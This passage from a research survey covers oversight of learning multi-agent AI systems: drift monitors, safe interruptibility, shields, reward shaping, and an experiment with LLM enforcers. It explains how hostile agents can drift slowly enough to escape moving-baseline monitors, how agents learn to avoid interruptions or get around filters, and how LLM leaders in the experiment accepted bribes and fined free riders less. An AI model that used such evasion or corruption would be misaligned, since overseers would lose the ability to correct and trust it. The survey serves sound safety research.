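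They also used the stand-in to simulate networks of up to 100,000 agents, with a fixed panel of 100 agents answering the questions in the larger networks. In some networks, the false answer reached more than half of the honest agents, yet the chart raised no more alarms than in matched networks with no hostile agent. But with 50 questions and at least 1,000 agents, the false answer reached every honest agent and alarms were 40 to 80 percent more frequent than in the matched networks. Operators have no matched network to compare with, so they might miss even that increase. The stand-in also cannot treat the information it receives as unreliable, as a stronger language model might, so these simulations are better evidence about the chart than about how far a falsehood would spread among current agents.

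### What is proved and what is conjectured

Helm and colleagues prove that a moving baseline can detect a lasting shift only for a limited time. The alarm depends on $(S_t - \hat\mu)/\hat\sigma$, where $S_t$ is the new reading and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the readings in the window. Adding the same amount to $S_t$ and to every reading in the window doesn't change this ratio. If the readings suddenly jump by 4 standard deviations, the mean of a 200-step window will have risen by 2 after 100 steps and by the full 4 after 200. From then on, alarms are exactly as frequent as before the jump.

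A second theorem shows that, under several assumptions, hostile agents can gradually move the group's behaviour by a given amount, up to some ceiling, while keeping the alarm rate as close as they like to the ordinary false-alarm rate. The moving baseline absorbs each small step before the next. Helm and colleagues prove that, with a fixed baseline, a useful change raises alarms almost constantly once it has shifted the average reading by more than $k$ standard deviations.

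They call the combined result the learning-security trade-off. A moving baseline tolerates learning but can miss slow harm, while a fixed baseline detects drift but also flags learning. The proof covers these two failures, but it does not show that a fixed baseline catches all harm. If one of the ten agents takes another's share, for example, the total stays at 80, and a chart of the total shows no change, whatever its baseline.

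Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that under suitable conditions no monitor can both tolerate genuine learning and detect harmful drift from every possible adversary. This plainly holds when useful and harmful changes produce readings with the same distribution, because a monitor that relies on those readings alone must raise alarms equally often for both. It is not yet known how much a monitor can do when the distributions differ.

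Lau and Tay (2019), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*, studied how to detect a harmful change when a harmless one can also occur. For example, a sensor on a motor records how much a bearing vibrates. The vibration changes when the bearing fails, but also when the motor goes from idle to active, which is harmless. Lau and Tay's monitor compares how well recent readings fit the best explanation that includes a fault with how well they fit the best explanation that doesn't. The explanation without a fault may include a switch from idle to active at any time. They prove that the monitor's detection delay approaches the shortest possible as the operator demands fewer false alarms.

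A monitor can therefore ignore one kind of change and detect another, but only if the operator knows how the readings are distributed in all four combinations of idle or active and healthy or faulty. Because a bearing doesn't adjust its behaviour to avoid detection, Lau and Tay's result doesn't refute the conjecture for adversaries who adapt. It does show that a general theorem would have to specify how harm differs from learning and how much of that difference the operator knows.

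### Stable and independent readings

The theorem on gradual harm assumes that, without hostile agents, the readings are independent and always follow the same distribution. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true in practice or even in their own simulation. If it were true, a moving baseline would be unnecessary, since a fixed one would work well for a process that never changes.

Dependence between readings can greatly change the number of false alarms. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the example of a CUSUM designed to raise one false alarm every 200 readings on average. It raises one every 38 readings if neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, and one every 743 if the correlation is −0.5. Correlation is likely in a group that learns, because agents that remember yesterday's answers will tend to give similar answers today.

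The large simulations also depart from the theory. For each kind of network, Helm and colleagues checked the chart 4,800 times without hostile agents. Independent, normally distributed readings should have produced at least 13 false alarms at three standard deviations. Several of the networks produced one or none, so the alarm rate on such a chart can't be taken from a standard table.

The usual way to handle correlation between readings is to predict each reading from earlier ones and chart the prediction errors. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests looking for changes in how each reading depends on the past. But as a group learns, that dependence may change, so the operator has to decide whether to keep the prediction model fixed or update it. This is the same choice as between a fixed and a moving baseline.

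Relaxing the assumption that readings are independent would not remove the blind spot. A constant added to every reading cancels out whether or not the readings are correlated, and Helm and colleagues say their results extend to readings whose correlation fades over time. Other assumptions in the theorem are harder to judge. For instance, it assumes that the expected movement in the reading is proportional to the amount of hostile behaviour, up to a limit, and nobody has derived that from how agents behave.

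The method would also be difficult to use live. Helm and colleagues calculated the group's positions from the whole run at once, so each reading depended partly on later data. A live monitor would have to set its map using an early reference period, and a hostile agent already active in that period could distort the baseline for all later readings.

### Judging outcomes against a stated limit

An operator can avoid part of the problem by monitoring harm instead of change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test for this. The operator chooses a measure of loss, such as the error rate, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The test raises an alarm when

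$$\hat L_t > \hat U + \varepsilon$$

where $\hat U$ is a cautiously high estimate of the loss before release and $\hat L_t$ is a cautiously low estimate of the average loss since. If $\hat U$ is 6 percent and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm comes once the data show with high confidence that the average error rate since release is above 11 percent.

Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the operator sets, however long the test runs and even if the data keep drifting. The proof assumes that the losses are bounded and that each case is independent of the others. Agents that copy one another's mistakes would violate the independence assumption.

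The operator can also use an absolute limit, such as the 100 units that the resource can supply to the ten agents. The monitor would then raise no alert as requests rose from 80 towards 100, whatever the reason. Because the limit is fixed, a slow overdraft would be no harder to detect than a fast one.

However, the operator must define harm in advance and learn the true outcomes of at least some cases, perhaps after a delay. An average since release can also hide a recent problem. If a system makes errors in 5 percent of its first 1,000 cases and 20 percent after that, the average doesn't reach 10 percent until case 1,500. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest detecting such changes by starting a new test at every step, which takes more computation. Small harms still take longer to find. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected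 delay is longer when the loss has increased less.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines outcome monitoring with a baseline that adapts. Its example is a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from a patient's age. If somewhat younger patients start to arrive, the monitor gives more weight to past patients of similar ages and raises no alarm. If the patients are much older than any in the earlier data, reweighting can't help, so the monitor raises an alarm. A second monitor tracks only the patients' ages. If predictions get worse but the ages haven't changed, the disease itself has probably changed, for example because of a new microbe. Distinguishing a change in the patients from a change in the disease helps an operator decide what to fix, but it also depends on learning which patients developed sepsis.

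These methods make the conjecture matter less in practice where people can measure the harm they care about. They cannot detect an influence that leaves the measured outcome within its tolerance, so they don't provide security in Helm and colleagues' broad sense.

### Keeping a fixed anchor

Often, nobody knows promptly whether a language-model agent's output was right. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* reports that the most common practice is to have another language model grade the output. The grader may also change, for instance when its provider updates it, so a falling score could mean either that the system got worse or that the grader became stricter.

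Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes changes in the judge from changes in the system it monitors by using an anchor, a fixed set of items that people graded before monitoring began. The current judge regrades some of these items at regular intervals. Because the items and the human grades stay fixed, a growing gap between the judge's grades and the human grades must come from a change in the judge.

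Two monitors run side by side, one on the system's scores and one on the anchor. Each works like a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. An operator can therefore check the monitors after every score without increasing the risk of a false alarm. The common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores each time a new one arrives. In Li's experiments, that gave a false alarm on 75 percent of streams in which nothing had changed.

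Li's method detected an unannounced change of judge model in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another. But if both monitors raise an alarm at about the same time, the method attributes the alarms to the judge, so a real decline in the system at that moment would go undetected for a while.

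An anchor keeps the measuring instrument constant while the agents change. It must consist of items whose right answers stay the same, so in the simulation by Helm and colleagues, the 40 permanent questions could serve as an anchor but the ten changing ones could not. An anchor cannot show whether the agents' new behaviour is good.

### Several monitors, and more to look at

Factories often run an ordinary chart and a CUSUM together, since the ordinary chart detects large shifts sooner and the CUSUM detects small ones sooner. Helm and colleagues suggest doing the same with moving baselines, because one chart may detect a gradual change that the other misses. In the drift example, the average reading sits about 0.9 standard deviations above the moving window's mean. This is too small a difference to trigger the ordinary chart, but it exceeds a CUSUM's usual allowance of 0.5, so the running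 total would grow until it raised an alarm.

Both monitors still respond to how fast the group changes, not to whether the change is harmful. The CUSUM would raise the same alarm if the agents were improving, and neither monitor would detect a slow enough drift. Each added monitor also adds false alarms. Under Bourazas's formula for a CUSUM that watches for both rises and falls, two one-sided totals that each give a false alarm every 400 readings together give one every 200. It is more useful to combine monitors with different standards, such as a moving chart for sudden changes and a fixed limit on measured harm for slow ones.

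An overseer may also be able to examine more than the agents' answers. Helm and colleagues used only questions and answers, but they expect that an overseer could detect harmful drift earlier from a model's internal activity, written reasoning, tool use or memory changes. In their simulation, only one agent receives updates to a changing question. A log of memory changes would show whether a new answer came from that agent, which an overseer cannot tell from the answer alone.

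Some evidence suggests that failures in single agents can be detected earlier. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which applies CUSUM alarms to the observable behaviour of language-model agents, cites work in which probes of a model's internal activity predicted failure from the first round, substantially earlier than was possible from its behaviour. But probes also need a baseline, and an agent's internal activity may change when its weights or memory change. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist even with this kind of access, but leave the question open.

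## Intervening without corrupting what agents learn

An overseer who acts on an alarm changes what the agents experience, so they may learn from the intervention itself. Suppose an engineer always stops a delivery robot on the same street to check its battery. The robot earns less on that street and may learn to avoid it, although nothing is wrong with the street. Other robots waiting behind it may learn to avoid the street too.

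### Six kinds of intervention

Interventions differ in which part of the system they change, and therefore in what the agents can learn from them.

- Pausing an agent stops it from acting for a while. If the lost time costs it reward, the agent may learn to avoid whatever it was doing when the pause came.
- Overriding an action replaces the agent's choice with another. An overseer might clamp a request for 12 units of a shared resource to 10. An agent that cannot see the clamp learns that asking for 12 brings 10, the same as asking for 10, so it has no reason to ask for less. Its requests may cause harm as soon as someone removes the clamp.
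- Changing rewards, for instance by adding a fine, gives the agent a different goal. Its new habits can outlast the fine until it has learned that the fine is gone.
- Limiting communication prevents agents from copying one another's mistakes, but also from sharing discoveries. In the simulation by Helm and colleagues, agents could learn most of the changing answers only by asking others.
- Freezing learning means that the frozen agent learns nothing. Its neighbours continue to learn, and they may learn to exploit an agent whose behaviour has become predictable.
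- Rolling back restores an earlier copy of the agent's weights or memory. The agent loses the harmful lesson and every useful one since that copy. If its incentives are the same as before, it may learn the harmful behaviour again, and the other agents keep whatever they learned from it.

### How one agent learns from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted it to stop fetching boxes.

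Their solution begins by treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy, instead of as an event in its environment. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the policy it follows when someone can interrupt it is

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the situation $s$ calls for an interruption and 0 if it doesn't, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is what the agent does when interrupted, such as stopping, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if $\theta_t$ can rise towards 1 while $\pi$ still approaches the best policy for a world with no interruptions. This has to hold whatever the operator's reasons for interrupting and whatever the agent does when interrupted.

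Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Many learners store a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action. After an action brings reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, the learner moves the stored value towards a target. Two common methods use different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

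The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose a move earns no reward itself but leads to a state where the best action is worth 10. Half the time, an operator forces the agent to stop there, which is worth 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Q-learning always uses a target of 9. Sarsa uses 9 or 0, so it values the move at about 4.5. If another move is worth 6, the Q-learner still prefers the first move, while the Sarsa learner switches to the second and so avoids the operator.

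Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it replaces the forced action in its update target with one drawn from its own policy. The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to other kinds of override and other learning methods. Methods that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward give an agent reason to adapt to an overseer, because it can get more reward by moving to situations where interventions are rarer or by choosing actions that do not trigger them. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search over policies could easily be made safe. Developers mostly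 train language models with methods that adjust the policy directly, so the guarantee for Q-learning does not apply to those models.

### Two cars on a narrow road

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from an interruption to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Bob rides in the rear car and never touches the controls. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over to brake, but he is afraid to do so when Bob's car is too close.

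Suppose Bob's car earns 10 points a minute at full speed and 4 when Adam's braking slows it down, and loses 1 point a minute for following too closely. Adam brakes in half the minutes, unless Bob's car is close.

| Bob's car | Average points a minute if Adam never brakes | Average points a minute if Adam brakes when he dares |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance | 10 | 7 |
| Follows closely | 9 | 9 |

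Bob's car does best by keeping its distance when there are no interruptions, but interruptions make it better to follow closely, because Adam then never brakes. If snow falls and Adam needs to slow down, his override still works, but using it is too dangerous because Bob's car is so close behind.

Making only Adam's car learn safely would not help, because the car that learns the harmful lesson is Bob's, which nobody interrupts. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that even if each car used a method that is safe for a single agent, that would not be enough. They also note that a malicious Adam could brake deliberately to teach Bob's car dangerous habits.

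### Learners that see everyone's actions and learners that don't

The single-agent definition compares what an agent learns with the best policy. In a group, that best policy is a moving target, so El Mhamdi and colleagues define safety by the individual steps of learning instead. Their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two conditions. First, the agents must still try every action in every state without end, even as the probability that interruptions take effect rises towards 1. Second, interruptions must not affect what an agent learns from a given experience:

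$$P\bigl(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t, \theta\bigr) = P\bigl(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t\bigr)$$

The left side is the probability of agent $i$'s next set of Q-values, given all agents' current Q-values $Q_t$, the state $s_t$, the recorded action $a_t$ and the interruption probabilities $\theta$. The equation requires that this probability not depend on $\theta$.

Whether an agent satisfies the definition depends on what it records. A joint-action learner stores a value for every combination of the agents' actions. Bob's car would store 10 for keeping its distance while Adam's car drives at speed, and 4 for keeping its distance while Adam's car brakes. More braking makes the second case more common but changes neither value. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners satisfy the definition if they explore enough and use an update rule, such as Q-learning's, that does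 not itself depend on interruptions.

However, the car still has to use these values to choose an action. If it chooses by predicting how often Adam's car will brake, interruptions affect its behaviour through that prediction. El Mhamdi and colleagues say that the definition would have to cover such predictions too. Joint-action learning also becomes impractical in large groups, because there are too many combinations of actions to store.

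An independent learner stores values only for its own actions. Bob's car would average the 10s and 4s into a single 7, and the average would change with Adam's habits. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent Q-learners fail the definition even in a very simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if they match. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 but explores in a fifth of rounds by choosing at random, so it plays 0 in 10 percent of all rounds. If interruptions force it to play 1 nine times out of ten, it plays 0 in only 1 percent. The first agent then earns a point from choosing 0 only a tenth as often as before, and it cannot tell why.

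### Throwing away interrupted experience

The remedy is to tell every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted, and to have all of them ignore the steps with an interruption. In the car example, this removes the minutes in which Adam braked. The remaining minutes average 10 for keeping a distance and 9 for following closely, so Bob's car learns what it would have learned without interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners satisfy the definition under this rule.

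The proof requires that the decision to interrupt does not depend on how the step turns out. Suppose a risky manoeuvre earns 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 100 the tenth time, for an average of −1. If an operator intervenes only after things go wrong, and the agents then discard those steps, the remaining steps average 10. The agents would learn to prefer the manoeuvre to a safe one that earns 5. Orseau and Armstrong likewise warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to bias learning.

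Discarding experience also loses a larger share of it as the group grows, because interrupting any one agent removes that step for all of them. If each agent independently has a 5 percent chance of interruption at each step, a group of ten keeps about 60 percent of its experience, and a group of a hundred keeps about 0.6 percent.

Even when the remedy works, it protects each step of learning but not the final result. Interruptions still push the agents into some situations more often than others, which may determine which pattern of behaviour the group settles into if several are possible. The theorems cover agents that store their values in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to later work, but expected that a network might learn too much from the situations that interruptions make common. For language-model agents that learn by keeping notes, the closest equivalent to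 the remedy would be to leave interrupted work out of the notes.

### Rewards that leave the equilibria unchanged

Overseers can also guide agents by adding to their rewards, but a careless bonus may teach an agent to go in circles to collect it repeatedly. Potential-based reward shaping prevents this. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

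$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ignoring the discount, an agent that moves from a potential of 5 to one of 10 receives 5, and it loses 5 if it moves back. Over a whole run, each state's potential enters once as a gain and once as a loss, so nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total depends only on the starting state $s_0$, so it is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore does not change how policies rank against each other.

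*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended this result to groups of agents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Since shaping changes an agent's total reward by the same amount whatever it does, an agent that had nothing to gain from switching policies still has nothing to gain. The game therefore keeps the same equilibria, however many agents receive the extra payments.

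Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko prove that it has the same effect as starting an agent with different Q-values, which changes what the agent tries first and so what the others experience. They tested this in a two-agent game in which the first agent can choose a safe option with a reward of 9. Otherwise, the agents receive 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents learned to match 72 percent of the time. With potentials that encouraged matching, they always did. With potentials that encouraged mismatching, they never learned to match. They didn't learn to mismatch either, because mismatching is not an equilibrium, and they settled on the safe option instead.

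Devlin and Kudenko gave agents a bonus of 30 for reaching the mismatched state, plus smaller bonuses on the way there, and subtracted nothing when the agents left. This changed the equilibria, and the agents learned to mismatch, which potential-based bonuses could not make them do.

An overseer therefore cannot remove a harmful equilibrium with potential-based payments. Suppose the ten agents that share 100 units can each ask for 10 or 11. The eleventh unit brings an agent a net gain of 0.8 whatever the others do, so all ten asking for 11 is an equilibrium. A fine of 1.5 on the eleventh unit turns this gain into a loss of 0.7 and ends the overdraft. But the agents have learned to avoid the fine rather than the overdraft. If the supply later rises to 120 units, the eleventh unit does no damage, yet the fine still exceeds the gain from it. The agents keep asking for 10 each, leaving 20 units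 unused, until someone changes the fine.

Penalties that escalate with repeated violations, as in Alqithami's framework, and sanctions set by an AI leader also change the agents' incentives. Shaping is the better choice if the game already has a harmless equilibrium and the agents only need help finding it.

### Shields and what they prevent agents from discovering

A shield is a filter that blocks unsafe actions before they take effect. Langlois and Everitt describe a simple version that spreads the probability of the blocked actions over the permitted ones, in proportion to how likely each already was. If an agent would choose A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and the shield blocks A, the agent chooses B 60 percent of the time and C 40 percent.

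When a shield blocks an action, the agent never finds out what that action would have done. If the shield caps requests at 10 units and the supply has risen to 120, no agent can discover that requesting 12 would now be safe.

Shields are hard to reconcile with the theory of safe interruptibility for the same reason. Orseau and Armstrong show that interrupting an agent every time it enters some situation can prevent it from learning the best policy, because it never sees what happens otherwise. Their guarantee therefore requires that some interruptions be deliberately made to fail. In one of their schedules, the chance of failure is $c/\log t$ at step $t$. With $c = 0.1$, 1.4 percent of interruptions would still fail after 1,000 steps, and 0.7 percent after a million. Those failure rates might be acceptable in a simulator but would not be for a robot near a cliff.

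*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a supervisor can disable actions during learning without changing which policy is best for the agent, and shows how to build such a supervisor. The result assumes that the supervisor can disable any action, though it must always leave the agent some choice.

Whether an agent should ignore an override depends on how long the override will last. A car that a supervisor corrects only in training should not come to rely on the corrections, but an agent under a permanent shield can do better by taking it into account. Suppose a shield nearly always replaces action A, which has a reward of 10, with a stop that has a reward of 0, while a permitted action has a reward of 8. A Q-learner that has seen A succeed a few times will keep choosing A and almost always get 0, while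 an agent that takes the shield into account will choose the permitted action and get 8. Langlois and Everitt note a similar drawback for physical damage, since a robot that ignores changes to its actions will not learn to protect its motors. But an agent that responds to a shield may also look for ways around it. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned actions that fooled a trained filter.

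### A budget for false alarms

An unnecessary intervention wastes work and may teach the agents something false, so an overseer might want to limit in advance how often such interventions happen. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this when deciding whether to stop a single agent partway through a task.

The method begins with complete records of past runs, each marked as a success or a failure. A search program combines simple conditions into a monitor that is active during most steps of failing runs and fewer steps of successful ones. The monitor is active whenever at least one of its seven rules holds. One rule the program selected is that the agent has repeated failed actions at least 8 times in the last 50 steps.

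Being active at a single step proves little, so the method accumulates evidence by betting, much as Li's does. The evidence starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

$$\frac{e^{\lambda X}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\lambda}}$$

where $X$ is 1 if the monitor is active and 0 if it isn't, $p$ is a reference rate of activity and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. Chen and colleagues used $p = 0.78$ and $\lambda \approx 0.328$, so an active step multiplies the evidence by 1.066 and an inactive one by 0.768. The system stops the agent when the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the part of the error budget that the operator allows for the betting. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is 100. A run in which the monitor is active at every step reaches it at step 73.

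In its simplest form, the guarantee is that the system will stop at most a share $\alpha + \varepsilon$ of the runs that would have succeeded. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of successful runs in which the monitor's expected rate of activity, averaged over the run so far, is allowed to exceed $p$ at any point. Chen and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, which brings the total limit to 11 percent. Their full theorem accounts for the program having chosen the rules using the same runs that set the reference rate. It gives a weaker guarantee if replacing some of the training runs would have substantially changed the monitor's behaviour.

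They tested the method on 300 software-repair tasks with Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, using 180 tasks to build the monitor and 120 to evaluate it. Without the monitor, the agent would have succeeded on 22 of the 120. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, a false-alarm rate of 13.6 percent. This is slightly above 11 percent, but 22 runs are too few to show that the guarantee failed. With the monitor, the agent used 34 percent fewer tokens but completed 19 tasks instead of 22. That might be a good trade if computing is expensive and a person can retry the lost tasks, but not if each success is very valuable.

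The evidence can reveal little about an individual case. Two of the stopped runs reached the threshold at step 73 with exactly the same evidence, because the monitor was active at every step in both. Yet in one, the agent kept trying to replace text that was not in the file, while in the other it had already made the change the task needed.

The guarantee would be harder to apply to a group that learns, because it assumes that past and future runs of the same kind don't differ systematically, and learning makes them differ. The monitor's rules are also fixed, so they would go out of date as the agents changed. If an operator gave each of ten agents its own monitor with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and the errors were independent, the chance of wrongly stopping at least one agent would be 40 percent. That agent's neighbours might then learn from the mistaken stop, as in the car example. Chen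 and colleagues mention related work by Gauthier, Bach and Jordan that uses betting to detect agents in a group that deviate strategically, which is closer to what an overseer of many agents needs.

The guarantee also covers only when to intervene. Chen and colleagues state that an intervention's effect on the rest of the run depends on the application. An operator could stop the agent, give its task to a stronger model or require a new plan, and would have to test each option separately.

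### Resetting a team's conversation

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) tests the effect of an intervention on teams of language models. In one game, the first agent knows what a culprit looks like, the second has descriptions of ten suspects, and the two must identify the culprit by talking. A single confused agent can end the game with a wrong accusation. A monitor measures how uncertain the model is when it writes a suspect's number, and uses this and the turn count to predict whether the team will succeed. If the predicted chance is too low, the system restarts the game.

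One restart raised the success rate by 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 10.3 for Qwen 2.5, all now old models. Allowing a second restart increased the average gain from 9.0 to 11.8 points. In a version where every agent had the same role, the gains were between 4.1 and 7.0 points, and a second restart added nothing. Barbi and colleagues also found that the gains depended on having a good monitor, which suggests they didn't come only from the luck of a second attempt.

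In a second experiment, agents harvested fish from a shared stock and then discussed their plans. The system could not return fish already taken, so it could undo only the latest discussion, which the agents then repeated with no memory of the first. This improved results by up to 20 percent. However, the monitor has to learn from examples of success, and two weaker models failed the fishing game so consistently that there were almost none.

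Erasing the conversation resembles the remedy of discarding interrupted experience, since the agents keep nothing from the part that went wrong. These experiments therefore do not show what agents would learn from resets they remembered. If appearing uncertain led to resets and resets reduced their reward, agents might learn to sound more certain. A monitor that relies on uncertainty would then miss some of their confusion.

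## How agents change their behaviour in response to oversight

Agents that learn from their surroundings also learn from what their overseer does. Suppose the overseer of the ten agents that share 100 units starts to publish a log of every request and penalty. If the log shows that agent 7 took 12 units and lost its allocation for a day, the other agents have a reason to stay at 10. If it shows no penalty, they have a reason to ask for 12 themselves.

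In most of the experiments described here, the agents are language models with fixed weights. They adapt to what they read during a game or task, so their behaviour can change within a few rounds.

### A leader who can take payments

People cannot review every action in a large system, so operators may ask other AI agents to enforce norms. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) tested what happens when such an enforcer can take payments from the agents it polices. They ran 4,320 games with five players and 15 rounds each. One player was the leader throughout. In each round, every player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which paid each player $\rho$ points for every point in it. With $\rho$ at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, each point contributed returned less than a point to the contributor but between 1.5 and 3.5 points to the group.

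The leader could then fine the other players, within a budget. In two thirds of the games, players could also offer one another points, each with a private note. A leader who accepted an offer remained free to fine the player who made it. Player $i$'s earnings for the round were

$$\pi_i = 10 - c_i + \rho C - p_i + g_i - f_i$$

where $c_i$ is the player's contribution, $C$ is the total in the pool, $p_i$ and $g_i$ are the points the player paid to others and received from them, and $f_i$ is the fine. Payments move points between players, but fines remove them from the game.

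Take a round with $\rho = 0.5$. If all five players contribute everything, each earns 25. If one member contributes nothing, the pool holds 40 and pays everyone 20, so this free rider has 30 and the others have 20. A fine of more than 5 would make free riding worse than contributing. In games without disclosure, leaders running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with no instruction beyond maximising their own earnings, fined free riders 7.7 points on average if they had offered the leader nothing, and 1.8 if they had made an offer. With those fines, the free rider in the example would earn 22.3 without a bribe and 27.2 with a bribe of 1 point. The bribe therefore makes free riding profitable. (The fines are averages over games with different values of $\rho$ and different budgets, so the example gives only a rough idea of the incentive.)

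Baltaji and Varshney also made some leaders responsible for maximising the group's combined earnings, and told others to put the group first if its interests conflicted with their own. These leaders generally imposed much smaller fines, but they still favoured free riders who paid. With the first instruction, the average fine was 2.1 for free riders who did not pay and 0.4 for those who did. With the second, it was 2.3 and 0.7. The members compared had all contributed the same amount, nothing, but they chose for themselves whether to make an offer, so the comparison does not prove that the offers caused the leniency.

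Members adjusted their behaviour to leaders' responses. Those who escaped a fine after making an offer kept making offers and contributing nothing in 63 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the condition. When a leader refused an offer, the member who made it contributed 1.2 to 3.2 more points in the next round.

In groups running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, members almost never tried to pay the leader. Even so, when payments were possible and the leader had only its own earnings to consider, members contributed less, fines rose and the group earned less.

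### What disclosure changed

In half of the games, everyone could see a history of contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's answers and fines. In the other half, members could see only what had happened to them. In a third of the games, one member was also replaced by a simple script that contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point every round.

The table shows the group's average earnings per round in the games that allowed payments, first without disclosure and then with it. A group would earn 50 if nobody contributed and nobody paid a fine.

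| Model and leader's instruction | No scripted free rider | Scripted free rider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own earnings only | 84.7 → 78.5 (−7.3%) | 72.2 → 61.2 (−15.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, group's earnings too | 79.7 → 78.5 (−1.5%) | 66.7 → 58.5 (−12.4%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, group first | 91.8 → 90.0 (−2.0%) | 74.7 → 72.1 (−3.5%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own earnings only | 73.7 → 76.5 (+3.7%) | 60.7 → 58.0 (−4.5%) |
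| Claude Haiku 5.5, group's earnings too | 72.4 → 73.0 (+0.8%) | 60.2 → 56.5 (−6.1%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, group first | 63.2 → 69.0 (+9.1%) | 61.5 → 56.2 (−8.6%) |

Changes smaller than 4 percent could easily be due to chance. Of the seven larger changes, six are losses, and five of those occurred in games with the scripted free rider.

A free rider reduces earnings even if nobody reacts to it. If members contribute $\bar c$ on average and one of them stops, average earnings fall by $(\rho - \tfrac{1}{5})\,\bar c$, because everyone loses a return of $\rho \bar c$ while the free rider keeps $\bar c$. But the other players' reactions caused much of the loss. With disclosure, groups lost between 10.9 and 16.5 percentage points more than this formula predicts when the scripted free rider was added. Without disclosure, the extra loss was at most 9.0 points, and one kind of group lost less than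 predicted.

In the GPT-5.6 Luna groups, the history showed members that a player could contribute nothing, pay the leader 1 point and usually escape with a small fine. When this history was disclosed, members made larger offers to the leader and, if the leader had only its own earnings to consider, cut their contributions from 6.3 points to 3.1. Claude Haiku members still made almost no offers, but they contributed less under two of the three leader instructions. Baltaji and Varshney suggest that seeing a free rider discouraged them, even though the leader was punishing it.

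Disclosure clearly helped in one case, the Claude Haiku groups whose leaders put the group first. Members of these groups raised their contributions from 1.9 points to 2.8. However, the groups had started with the lowest earnings of all, and even after the improvement they earned less than the Claude Haiku groups whose leaders had only their own earnings to consider. The gain also turned into a loss once the scripted free rider joined.

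Disclosure does not seem to have been harmful in itself. In the games without any payments, GPT-5.6 Luna groups earned between 1 and 6 percent more with disclosure than without it, although Baltaji and Varshney did not test these differences, which are small compared with the variation between games. The harm may have come from agents seeing bribes and unpunished free riding in the history.

### The same game with people

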